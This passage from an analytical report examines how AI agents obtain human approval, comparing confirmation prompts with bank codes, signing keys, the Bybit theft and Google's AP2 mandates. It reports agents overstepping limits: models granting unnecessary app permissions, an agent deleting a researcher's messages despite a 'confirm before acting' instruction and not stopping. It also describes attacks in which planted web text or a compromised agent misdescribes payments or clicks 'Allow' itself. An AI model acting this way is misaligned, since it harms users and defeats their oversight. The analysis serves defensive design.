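The risk that a confirmation message misdescribes the action depends on which part of the agent's system writes the message. In WorkOS's sample code, ordinary code assembles it from the tool call. If the model calls for a refund of $2,400, the message contains $2,400, whatever the model has read. If the model writes the message itself, text planted on a web page could lead it to describe a transfer to the attacker as the monthly hosting bill. An attacker who has taken over the agent's server can put anything in the message.

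In *Financial-grade API*, a draft set of stricter rules for using CIBA in finance, Tonge, Heenan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that CIBA places extra trust in the party making the request. They require that party to sign each request so that the authorization server can later prove who sent it. The signature is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't ensure that the description in the request is true.

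Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* claims that even a compromised agent "can't execute sensitive actions without explicit human approval". A user could still lose money if the agent then takes a different action from the one approved. In WorkOS's example, the agent asks for a general permission to make payments, and the refund amount of $240 appears only in the message to the user. WorkOS advises developers to use the resulting access token once, for the approved refund. But the permission doesn't include an amount for the payment service to check, so a compromised agent could show the user $240 and refund $2,400.

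The structured details that Auth0 supports can close much of this gap. If the authorization server builds the phone's display from the same fields that limit the permission, the agent can't spend more than the amount shown on the phone, even if that amount is false. The payment service must enforce those limits, however, and structured details are optional in Auth0. Even accurate details may not be enough for a good decision, as the request to send report.csv in Hossain and colleagues' experiment showed.

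### Login requests that nobody made

The best figures on how people treat approval requests on their phones come from company logins. Many employees log in by entering a password and then tapping "Approve" on a phone notification, a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA). An attacker who has the password can trigger the same notification. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an attack called MFA fatigue, in which attackers send hundreds of requests in a short time until the employee approves one by accident, out of confusion or to stop the requests.

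Most users don't approve an attacker's request, but enough do for some attacks to succeed. Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. Cisco Talos examined 15,000 attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and found that users accepted 5%. The two rates are compatible because an attack can involve several requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of approval, at least one of five would be approved 4.9% of the time. Even at 1%, an attacker who has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request has a 63% chance of at least one approval.

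The name "fatigue" may be misleading, because people who approve an attacker's request may be mistaking it for their own login more often than giving in to repeated requests. In Cisco's data, most of the people who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Attackers also concentrated their requests between 8 and 9 a.m. US Eastern time, when many employees log in.

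Cisco also reports that in 25% of the cases its incident response team handled in early 2024, the underlying cause was a user accepting a fraudulent notification. Those cases come from companies that had already called for help, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

An approval rate of 1% to 5% is far lower than the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command, but the tasks are very different. An employee who isn't logging in can refuse any login request without reading it. An agent's user can't do the same, because his agent works in the background and sends legitimate requests when he isn't expecting them. WorkOS gives the example of a user who may be asleep when the agent needs an answer. So the login figures can't be applied to agents, and users will probably find a bad agent request harder to recognize than a false login.

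The usual remedy for false logins is number matching. The login screen shows a number (two digits in Microsoft's version), and the employee has to type it into her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on his screen, so she can't approve it by reflex. According to Weinert, number matching combined with information about the request's location and app eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. He doesn't report how many users or attacks the studies covered. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for notifications from its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

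NIST's guidelines of July 2025 apply the same principle to logins. They no longer allow a method in which the user sees a secret on each device and approves if the two match, because people tend to approve without comparing them. The user must now carry the secret from one device to the other. Picking it from a short list isn't enough, because the user could guess. CISA still regards number matching, which works this way, as an interim measure, weaker than login methods that resist phishing. An attacker can still get in by sending the victim the number, for instance by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

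Number matching could help an agent's user in one situation described by Tonge and colleagues, where a fraudster starts a request in the user's name at the same moment as a genuine one. If the genuine request shows a number on the user's laptop and he has to enter it on his phone, he can't approve the fraudster's request with that number.

Asking the user to type a number shown on his laptop wouldn't help with a misled agent. The request comes from his own agent, so the number is correct, and he can type it without looking at the payee, as AlZomai's participants typed their codes. The check also wouldn't work for an agent that runs while its user is out, because he can't see the number.

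CIBA has an optional safeguard called a user code, a secret that the user must supply before anyone can send a request to his phone. The agent's server must ask him for the code each time and may not store it. Because the user must be present at the start, the code suits a shopper at a till better than someone whose agent works overnight.

Limits on the number of requests are more practical. NIST recommends capping the number of notifications a service sends after the last successful login. WorkOS advises developers to treat a refusal as final and not to repeat an expired request automatically. Agents tend to look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so this advice needs to be enforced. The authorization server is a better place for the limit than the agent's own software, because an attacker who controls that software could remove the limit.

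### Approving in a chat app

WorkOS also names Slack, a workplace chat app, as a way for users to receive and answer an agent's requests. In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software posts a message such as "Delete 14 calendar events from March 3" with two buttons. The user taps one, and Slack reports the tap to the software. He needs no extra app and can answer wherever he reads his messages.

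This second channel has no secret of its own. A tap shows only that someone with access to the chat account approved the request. That is enough to stop an agent's mistake if the software waits for the answer and the user reads the message. It is much weaker against an attacker. Many people keep their chat app open on the computer where they work, so malware there could press the button for them. A thief with a stolen chat session could approve the request from another country. If the agent can use the account, perhaps because the user connected it to summarize messages, it may be able to approve its own request. In a shared conversation, a colleague might press the button without knowing what the user had asked for.

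A developer can avoid most of these problems by using the chat message only to alert the user. The message then contains no buttons, and the user approves the action in a separate app on his phone that asks for his fingerprint.

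## What the shared secret does in a bank and what an agent's prompt lacks

A bank's one-time code, unlike a tap in a chat app, shows that somebody had a particular device and, if the bank designed the code for payments, which payment they were confirming. The code can show this because it depends on a shared secret, a value known only to the customer's device and the bank. Most agents' confirmation prompts use no such secret, so they are open to some attacks that a bank's code prevents. This matters much less when the problem is an agent's own mistake.

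### How a token computes a code

Makers of tokens don't have to invent a method of their own, because M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, published one that anyone can use:

HOTP(*K*, *C*) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(*K*, *C*))

*K* is the shared secret and *C* is a counter that goes up by one each time the customer asks for a code. HMAC-SHA-1 is a standard function that scrambles the two into a string of 160 bits, and "Truncate" shortens that string to a code short enough to type. Anyone who knows *K* can repeat the calculation, but someone who has only seen earlier codes can only guess the next one.

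The document includes test values so that manufacturers can check their devices. With the text "12345678901234567890" as the secret and the counter at 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. HMAC-SHA-1 gives 20 bytes. In hexadecimal notation, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and a to f and takes two digits for each byte, they are 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab.
2. The last digit, b, stands for 11. The token therefore skips 11 bytes and takes the next four, c1397eea.
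3. It sets the first bit to zero. This gives 41397eea, which is 1,094,287,082 in decimal notation.
4. It keeps the last six digits, so the code is 287082.

With the counter at 2, the code is 359152. The bank has the same secret and its own copy of the counter, so it makes the same calculation and compares the results. If the customer has pressed the button a few times without using the codes, her counter is ahead of the bank's, so the bank also tries the next few values.

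Many tokens use a clock instead of a counter. In *TOTP*, M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011) replace *C* with the number of complete 30-second steps since the start of 1970. At 59 seconds past midnight on 1 January 1970, one step had passed, so the test secret would again have given 287082. At noon UTC on 5 December 2026, the count was 59,882,400. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that the bank accept a code from at most one step earlier, to allow for delays, so a thief who sees a code has at most a minute to use it.

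A thief without the secret can still guess the code. His chance of success is *sv*/10^*d*, where *s* is the number of counter values the bank tries, *v* the number of guesses he gets and *d* the number of digits in the code. With a six-digit code, one guess against one counter value has a one in a million chance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets security rules for electronic payments, requires banks to block access after at most five failures in a row, which puts his chance at one in 200,000. If the bank tries ten counter values for each guess, it rises to one in 20,000. These odds are for one account, and a criminal with the passwords to thousands of accounts could guess at each one.

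### Tying the code to the payment

Neither calculation includes any payment details, so a login code proves that someone used the token but not what they wanted to do. If a bank accepted the same kind of code for logging in and for paying, malware in a customer's browser could show her a false login page, take the code she typed and use it to confirm a transfer to the attacker without her knowledge.

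Transaction binding prevents this by making the payment details part of the calculation. *OCRA* (M'Raihi, Rydell and colleagues, 2011) extends the earlier method so that the token computes its code from the secret and a "challenge". The challenge is typically a random number from the bank when the customer logs in, but for a payment it can be the data the customer is confirming, such as the amount and the account number, or a value derived from that data.

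In the test values, the challenge SIG10000 gives the code 53095496, and SIG11000 gives 04110475 with the same secret. Changing one character of the challenge changes seven of the eight digits. If malware alters the account number after the customer has computed her code, the bank calculates with the account number it received, gets a different code and rejects the payment.

A code bound only to the payment details can be reused. The same secret and details always give the same code, so a thief who recorded the code for a £50 payment could submit that payment again. In *OCRA*, M'Raihi and colleagues warn of this risk when the calculation includes neither a counter nor the time. The EU regulation also requires banks to accept each code only once.

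A code protects only the details that went into it. An HSBC customer in Hong Kong types the payee's account number into her token but not the amount, so her code doesn't depend on the amount. If malware changed the payee, the code would be invalid, but it would still be valid if malware raised the payment from 100 to 10,000 Hong Kong dollars, and the bank would have to catch that change in some other way.

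The EU's version of transaction binding, called dynamic linking, requires that the customer can see the amount and the payee and that the code is specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen throughout the process, because tying the code to a payment is of little use if the screen shows her a different one.

The regulation leaves the technical design to banks. An industry group asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the customer's own device had to compute the code. The EBA answered that it didn't, as long as the bank links the code to the amount and payee before the customer's final authorization. A bank can therefore link the code to the payment on its own computers and use the customer's phone only to show her the payment and check who she is. She then relies on the bank to show her the same payment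 that it linked to the code.

When a phone replaces the token, the European Commission requires extra precautions because the phone also runs software unrelated to the bank. The banking app must run in a protected area separate from other programs, and the bank must have a way to make sure that nobody has altered the app or the phone.

### Three conditions for relying on a confirmation

A confirmation often has to convince someone other than the person who gave it. Suppose an agent tells a mail service that its user has approved the deletion of 400 messages. The service can rely on that claim only under three conditions.

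- **The agent can't produce the confirmation itself.** Otherwise the service can't distinguish an agent that asked its user from one that didn't.
- **The confirmation covers the exact action.** Otherwise the agent could use the user's approval to delete four newsletters as permission to delete 400 messages.
- **A party outside the agent's control checks it before the action runs.** Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent can skip the check.

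"The agent" here means both the AI model and the software around it, since an attacker may control either.

| | Can the agent produce it? | Does it cover the exact action? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's login code | Not without the token | No | The bank |
| Bank's code under the EU rule | Not without the customer's device | Yes, the amount and payee | The bank |
| "Allow" click in the agent's own app | Yes, if it controls the app or the screen | Only if the app runs what it showed | The agent's own software |

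An "Allow" click gives reasonable protection if the model is misled but the software around it still works. Text planted on a web page can lead the model to propose a harmful command, but the user still has to click the button.

Clicking "Allow" gives no protection once an attacker controls the software that waits for the click, or once the agent operates the screen on which the button appears. A thief guessing a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance on each try, and the bank locks him out after five, while software that controls the screen succeeds every time it clicks the button. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also points out that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

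The one-in-a-million figure applies only to an attacker who has to guess. An agent that can read its user's text messages can copy a code from them, and one that operates the phone with the banking app may be able to open the app and read the code there. The secret has to be out of the agent's reach, and a separate token achieves this better than most of the methods that have replaced it. The odds also don't matter if the user supplies a valid code without checking the details, as many of the bank customers who missed altered digits did.

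### When the agent answers the prompt

An agent that operates a phone also meets prompts intended for its user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines how four AI models respond to them. In one case, the user asks for a morning alarm, and the Clock app requests microphone access so that he can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without this access, so the agent should refuse or ask him. If the agent taps "Allow", the app keeps the access until somebody withdraws it, and the user may never know.

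The researchers inserted artificial pop-ups of this kind into 67 tasks in five Android apps. They tested each task with one permission request that it needed and, in separate runs, three that it didn't. The Gemini model granted 69.2% of the unnecessary requests, Qwen 56.1%, Doubao 26.8% and GPT-5 25.6%. The agents granted these permissions without an attacker trying to trick them. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

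The name on the request strongly affected whether the models granted it. While working in the calendar, they granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the Calendar app, and in none of 32 when the same request appeared to come from a music app. An attacker could try to exploit this by putting a familiar name on a malicious request.

Telling the agents to consider whether the task required the permission cut the share of unnecessary grants to between 2.6% and 22.7%. Stricter instructions cut it to 1.5% or less, but the agents then granted only 16% to 53% of the requests they should have accepted. Wrongly refusing a permission can also cause problems. For example, an alarm clock that can't send notifications may not wake anyone.

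Even if an agent had the judgement to refuse every unnecessary request, a tap on "Allow" wouldn't prove that a person had made the decision. The researchers suggest separating the part of the system that does the task from the part that grants permissions, though they haven't tested this design.

A confirmation is weaker still when it exists only as an instruction to the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) seems to refer to the same incident. It identifies the researcher as Meta's Summer Yue and the agent as OpenClaw, but says the agent deleted files from her Mac.

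Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. Software that halted every deletion until the researcher clicked a button would probably have prevented the damage without a secret, provided the agent couldn't click the button itself.

### What current agents ask of their users

Public descriptions of three companies' agents mostly support the claim that agents' confirmations have no secret behind them.

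| Agent | What the user supplies | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A choice in a prompt | Rules that block actions and, in auto mode, a reviewing model |
| Claude for Chrome | A click | A new prompt for some sensitive actions |
| Codex | An approval, in modes that ask for one | Fixed policies and limits set by the operating system |
| Dots, buying with ChatGPT Wallet | A check such as a face or fingerprint scan | A substitute card number |
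| Muse | An explicit approval for sensitive actions | A separate system that controls what leaves the machine |

Only purchases with ChatGPT Wallet require more than a choice on a screen, and their check meets the condition that the agent can't produce the confirmation. That check is for purchases, though, and Dots can also send email. Companies may also do more than they describe, so the table may omit a key that the user never sees.

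According to Anthropic, developers who run Claude Code from inside their own programs can have a program answer its permission requests. A company can use this to build its own approval screen. But Claude Code then receives the approval as a value that software returns, and the value doesn't show whether a person was involved.

Claude Code's auto mode has something like transaction binding. In many sessions, a server rather than the user's computer arranges the review of each action. If other software changes the action after the review, Claude Code can refuse to run it. This ties the approval to what the reviewer saw, as dynamic linking does for payments, although a model gives the approval instead of the user.

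The browser version, Claude for Chrome, lets the user allow one action or every action on a website. Even with the broader permission, it asks again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. For Codex, Yan lists approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox, which is a restricted area that the operating system enforces. The sandbox limits the damage from bad or missing approvals.

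OpenAI also offers companies agents for their staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that can change data require human approval by default, but that the person who builds the agent can change this, so a colleague who uses the agent depends on the builder's settings. ChatGPT agent, a browsing product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, did use a key to sign every request it sent to a website. The signature let the website verify that the request came from ChatGPT agent, but not that the user had approved it.

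Muse comes closest to having an outside check. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that runs on its own secure computer in the cloud, with whatever access the user gives it. Axios reports that a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that Meta stores the user's login details where Muse can't see them.

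If the separation works, a web page that manipulates Muse can't also make Sentinel send an email. But Meta, quoted in Gear Live (2026), says Sentinel runs on the same machine, "kept apart from Muse at the system level". Meta also runs both systems. This separation may be enough for a user who trusts Meta and worries about malicious web pages. But a shop or mail service that receives a request from Muse has to trust Meta that the user approved it, whereas a bank can check its customer's code itself.

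### Actions that don't reduce to an amount and a payee

Payments are unusually easy to bind because the amount and the payee fit on a small screen and describe most of what matters about the transaction. Emails and shell commands are harder to bind. An email has recipients, text and perhaps attachments, and a shell command can start a program thousands of lines long.

A device can compute a code from all of that. It can reduce a file of any size to a short "hash", a kind of digital fingerprint, and use that as the challenge, so that changing a single letter of the file would make the code invalid. But a person can't read a hash, so the user sees a summary, and the code covers a file he hasn't read. In the example of report.csv, a code bound to the file and the recipient would guarantee that this exact file went to this auditor, but the file would still contain the raw invoice rows.

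The effect of some actions also depends on when they run. A payment of £50 to a given account is the same payment tomorrow, but a command to delete everything in the downloads folder will also delete any file that has arrived since the user approved it, even though the command is the same. A developer could bind the approval to a list of the files instead, but then the user would have to read the list.

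Banks have the same difficulty with large batches of payments. When a company pays all its staff at once, the EU regulation ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. The code can cover all of them, but the clerk who confirms the batch will probably check little more than the total.

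Agents also have to act before anyone knows the exact details. A user may want a shirt for less than $30 without caring which shop sells it. The EU regulation partly addresses this problem for card payments by letting the customer consent to an exact sum, which the bank sets aside and the code then covers. An agent's user could similarly confirm a spending limit. This would cap his loss, but the agent could still buy a shirt he doesn't want.

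Standing approvals also differ. Banks in the EU may skip the usual confirmation for online payments of up to €30, but only while the skipped payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. They may also skip it for payees on a list of trusted recipients, but the customer has to go through the full confirmation to create or change that list. An agent's user can often grant a much broader permission with one click on "Always allow". Developers could copy banks by asking for stronger proof when someone grants a standing approval.

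The regulation also lets a bank replace the customer's confirmation with an automated assessment of a payment's risk, much as auto mode replaces the user's review. This is allowed only for payments below a certain amount, and only while the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment does not exceed a set reference rate. Auditors must review the bank's method and its reported fraud rates at least once a year. Anthropic, by contrast, decided based on its own tests that automatic review could replace most prompts.

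### Who pays when a confirmation fails

Banks have a financial reason to make their confirmations reliable. Under the EU's payment services directive, a bank generally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorize, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank's record that somebody used her code isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment.

This arrangement works because money is replaceable. A bank can put €500 back into an account, but nobody can take back an email that a competitor has already read, and a refund doesn't restore a deleted mailbox that had no backup. Purchases are the easiest agent actions to insure. Muse's purchases go through Stripe's payment service, Link, and Meta calls Muse the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, according to TechRepublic.

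In a dispute, the parties also need evidence of what the user approved. If the user denies clicking "Allow", the developer can produce only a log that its own software wrote. The code from a bank's token is better evidence because a stranger couldn't have computed it. But the bank knows the same secret and could have computed the code, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute with the bank. A signing key that never leaves the user's device avoids this problem.

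No secret stops a customer from confirming a payment to a criminal who has deceived her. Suppose a caller claims to work in her bank's fraud department and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She enters the payment herself, sees the correct amount and payee, and computes a valid code. The confirmation meets all three conditions, and she loses her savings. In the early 2020s, UK bank customers lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year to this scheme, known as authorized push payment fraud. In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, so a customer there who confirms a payment with a valid code no longer necessarily bears the loss.

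These losses don't show that the secret is useless, because they don't measure how much criminals would steal if they could confirm payments without the customer. Some criminals may have turned to deceiving customers because codes are hard to forge.

A criminal can deceive an agent with a false invoice instead of phoning the user. The user is then better placed in one respect than a bank customer deceived by phone, because he hasn't spent half an hour listening to a convincing story and may notice a payee he doesn't recognize. But the agent may repeat the false story when it explains why the payment is due, and a user who believes it will enter a code as readily as he would click a button.

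How much a shared secret would help an agent's user therefore depends on what he needs protection from. It would help against malware that presses the button for him or a thief who has stolen his session. It would do little about the agent's own errors, which played a part in more than half of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. Nobody had to forge anything in those cases, and a prompt without a secret could have prevented some of the damage if it had appeared in time and the user had understood it.

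## Agent confirmations that are tied to a key

A bank can check a customer's code because it holds a copy of the secret in the customer's token. That works for one bank and one customer, but an agent may deal with dozens of shops and services. If they all held the same secret, any of them could forge the user's approval. If each held a different one, the user would need dozens of secrets. A signing key avoids both problems because others can check a signature without being able to produce one.

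### One number to sign, another to check

A signing key has two halves. The user's device keeps the private key and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. An old method called RSA can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and software has reduced the details of an action to a hash of 4.

1. The device raises the hash to the power of the private key, which gives 4^7 = 16,384. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
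2. The checker raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves 4, which matches the hash.
3. If someone alters the action so that its hash is 5, the results no longer match and the checker rejects the signature.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7, because 33 is easy to split into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, which is too large to split this way. Most of the devices below use a different calculation with shorter signatures, but the two halves have the same roles.

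A thief who copies a bank's list of shared secrets can compute every customer's codes. Storing public keys instead prevents this, because a public key can't be used to sign anything. However, the checker must have the correct public key for each user, because an attacker who registers his own key in a user's name can approve whatever he likes.

Digital signatures are too long to type. A common kind has 64 bytes, or about 150 decimal digits, so the device has to connect to a computer or phone. The connection spares users the copying that bank customers disliked, but the device signs whatever the computer sends it. HSBC customers in Hong Kong, by contrast, type the payee's account number into their tokens themselves.

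### A touch for a $500,000 transfer

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a joint design for companies whose agents take high-stakes actions. Yubico makes a security key called the YubiKey, a small device that holds signing keys and connects to a computer by USB or to a phone by touching it. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting describes the design in a post on Yubico's website.

An agent built with IBM's software proposes an action, and a "consent engine" compares it with the company's policy. Routine actions go ahead. For a high-risk action, the agent has to wait while Auth0 uses CIBA to send a named person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". That person reviews the request and, if the stakes are high enough, touches a YubiKey to approve it.

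According to Kaul, the touch ensures that the approver is physically present, that nobody can replay the approval, and that the approval is tied to a specific verified identity. These are a vendor's claims, and they depend on details that the post doesn't give. A YubiKey's ordinary touch sensor responds to any finger, so unless the system also requires a PIN or fingerprint, a colleague could approve a request with a key left in a laptop.

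What an auditor can verify also depends on what the key signs. In an ordinary login, it signs a random number from the server together with some data about the login. If the design uses the key this way, the signature proves who approved something, but only Auth0's records connect it to the $500,000, so the auditor would have to trust those records. If the key signs the transfer itself, the auditor can check the approval independently.

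### Four steps to a signature

Version 5.8 of the YubiKey's built-in software, which Yubico (2026) launched on 21 July, lets the key sign something other than a login. Yubico's *Beyond the login* gives the example of requiring someone to touch the key before an agent changes the structure of a live database. The procedure in Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* has four steps.

1. **Setup.** The user touches the key once. It creates two pairs of keys, keeps the private halves and hands over the public ones.
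2. **A new public key.** From these public halves, a server derives as many further public keys as it wants without needing the YubiKey. Each comes with a "ticket" that the YubiKey will need later.
3. **Signing.** The user's computer typically reduces the action to a hash and sends it to the YubiKey with the ticket. The user touches the key. It works out the matching private key, signs the hash, returns the signature and discards that private key.
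4. **Checking.** Anyone with the derived public key can verify the signature with standard software. They need neither a secret nor a YubiKey.

The second step protects privacy. If a user signed everything with the same key, two shops could compare their records and find that they had the same customer. With derived keys, the shops can't tell that the signatures came from one device.

Yubico warns developers not to use the feature in production, because its details will change before general release. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists it as "Preview only". Yubico's models for buyers who need US government certification still run the older version.

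The YubiKey signs exactly the bytes it receives and requires one touch for each signature. Signing exact bytes makes the method flexible, but the developer has to prevent replay, for instance by adding a number that the checker accepts only once.

### What a touch proves

An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins, makes a stronger claim for the new feature. It describes a touch as proof that "a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now". A signature can prove only part of this claim.

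| Claim | Does the signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| The private key signed these exact bytes | Yes |
| Somebody touched the device | Yes, if the checker knows that this key never signs without a touch |
| The right person touched it | Not without a PIN or fingerprint, and people can share a PIN |
| It happened just now | Only if the bytes include something recent, such as a number the checker has just issued |
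| The screen showed the same action | No |
| The person read and understood it | No |

"Consciously" is therefore the weakest part of the claim. AlZomai's participants consciously copied their codes and still missed altered account numbers. Neither Kaul's post nor Yubico's launch announcement reports a test of whether people read a request more carefully when they have to touch a key. They might, because reaching for a device interrupts the habit of clicking, but they might also learn to touch the key whenever prompted.

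The touch does satisfy the first of the three conditions for relying on a confirmation, that the agent can't produce it, because software that controls the screen can't press a metal contact. Malware on the user's computer can get a signature only when he touches the key for some other reason, and each touch produces only one. He might then notice that the action he meant to approve never happened.

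The YubiKey has no display, so the user has to read the action on a computer or phone. Malware could show the user a $50 refund and send the key the hash of a $5,000 one. The key cannot detect this because it cannot compare the hash with what the screen shows. The checker would then receive a valid signature for the $5,000 refund, even though the user remembers approving one for $50.

### Three valid signatures and $1.5 billion

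This is roughly what happened to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a "cold wallet", an account whose signing keys are kept offline. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to sign each transaction. They signed through a web service called Safe{Wallet}, using Ledger hardware devices that hold the keys and have their own small screens.

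BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) traces the theft to an attacker who tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer and compromised the developer's computer. The attacker then planted code in the web service to target only Bybit's transactions. When Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets, the website displayed that transfer but sent the Ledger devices a different transaction, which would replace the software controlling the sending wallet with the attacker's version. The staff signed it, and the attacker emptied the wallet of about $1.5 billion.

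Nobody forged a signature or stole a signing key. The usual advice to check the web address wouldn't have helped, because the approval screen showed the correct address and a Safe link, according to an account Schneier (2025) quotes in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*. Requiring three signers didn't help because they all relied on the same website, so they amounted to a single check against an attack on what it displayed.

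The devices' own screens were the remaining safeguard. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last, and according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* he said that he hadn't checked the data on his device. It's unclear how much he would have learned by checking. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) names "blind signing" as one of two reasons the signers couldn't see what they were signing. In blind signing, the device can't translate a transaction into readable terms, so the user approves a hash or a string of code.

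No AI agent was involved, but with $1.5 billion at stake, the signers presumably had more reason to be careful than almost anyone who approves an agent's request. A separate screen would help an agent's user only if it received the action from a source other than the agent's own software and described it in terms the user could judge. A payment can be described by its amount and payee, but a database command is much harder to describe in such terms.

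### Payment details that the browser displays

*Secure Payment Confirmation*, from the web standards body the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is meant to ensure that what online shoppers sign matches what they are shown. In an ordinary purchase, the shop's web page displays the total, so a malicious page can display a false one. With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the payment instead of the shop's page.

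1. The customer's bank sends the shop a random number and a list of the signing keys registered to her.
2. The shop passes these to the browser with its name, the amount and the card.
3. The browser shows the payment in its own window. The customer agrees and confirms with a fingerprint, for example, or a security key.
4. Her device signs the payment details and the random number together, and the shop forwards the signature to the bank.
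5. The bank checks the signature and the details before it authorizes the payment.

According to W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a malicious website can't bypass the browser's display or tamper with the signed details. This protection would have been relevant to the Bybit attack, where the attacker's code ran inside a web page. It doesn't apply if malware controls the browser itself.

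The method also suits agents that operate a browser, since the agent can't supply the fingerprint. But if a fake shop has fooled the agent, the browser will correctly display the fake shop's name, and the customer still has to recognize that it's fake. The signature covers the shop, the amount and the currency, but not what the customer thought she was buying.

The standard wasn't finished in late 2026. W3C published its latest draft on 2 July and needs two independent browser implementations before the standard can move to the next stage. Chrome supports the method. A Chromium developer reported that keys tied to a single device were available on macOS and Windows, and Jacobs (2026) replied to that report on a W3C mailing list in February. Banks need such keys because people can copy an ordinary passkey, a signing key that replaces a password, between their devices, and some regulators want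 proof that the customer has a particular device. According to Chromium's *Intent to Prototype*, a related function is expected to remain limited to Chromium browsers for the foreseeable future. The new YubiKeys work with the method, so customers can use it to confirm a payment with a hardware device without relying on Yubico's signing preview.

### Signing a purchase before it exists

Secure Payment Confirmation requires the customer to be present when she pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a "mandate" as a signed statement of what the user has authorized. One mandate describes the purchase and goes to the shop, and another describes the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

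If the user is present, the shop first signs the final list of goods and the price. The agent passes these details to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user, confirms the user's identity and signs the mandates. The shop and the payment companies then check the mandates. AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to run the trusted surface, so text planted on a web page can't make it misdescribe the purchase. This rule is stricter than CIBA's, under which the agent's server writes the message.

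If the user will be absent, he signs an "open" mandate that sets limits instead of naming a final purchase. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The open mandate contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own private key and presents both mandates. The shop checks that the purchase is within the limits. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that if the shop can't tell, it can reject the purchase and have the user approve it himself.

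The limits protect the user only where software can check them. A shop can compare a price with $1,000, but "close to the main stage" has to be translated into a list of acceptable tickets, and the agent may have to write that list before the seats are on sale. Whatever the user can't express as a rule is left to the agent's judgement. An attacker who misleads the agent could sell the user two seats in the back row for $999, and every signature would still be valid.

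An open mandate also makes the user decide earlier, with less information. He avoids a prompt at midnight when the tickets go on sale, but he approves a range of purchases without seeing the one he will get. In Yan's experiment, people often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, so a user's preferences may change between signing the mandate and the purchase.

A mandate that covers several purchases requires fewer signatures but exposes more money to misuse. If a user divides a budget *B* equally among *n* mandates, he signs *n* times, and an attacker who misuses one can take at most *B*/*n*. With $1,000 a month, he can sign 20 times and risk $50 each time, or sign once and risk the whole amount. AP2's rule for checking a list of items doesn't yet support splitting one mandate across several checkouts. Later extensions could add this, but according to the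 documentation they would have to prevent duplicate orders.

Restricting a mandate's shop, items and duration reduces the risk without adding prompts. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. A sample mandate in the documentation allows one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop and expires after an hour. This is far narrower than "Always allow", but it expires too soon for someone waiting weeks for a price to fall.

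The agent's provider signed the sample. AP2 lets the provider's key stand in for the user's if the shop and the payment companies trust that provider. The signature then proves that the provider vouches for the user's consent. This is more convenient because the user needs no key, and it still prevents others from altering the mandate. But in a dispute between the user and the provider, the signature is no better as evidence than the log of an "Allow" click.

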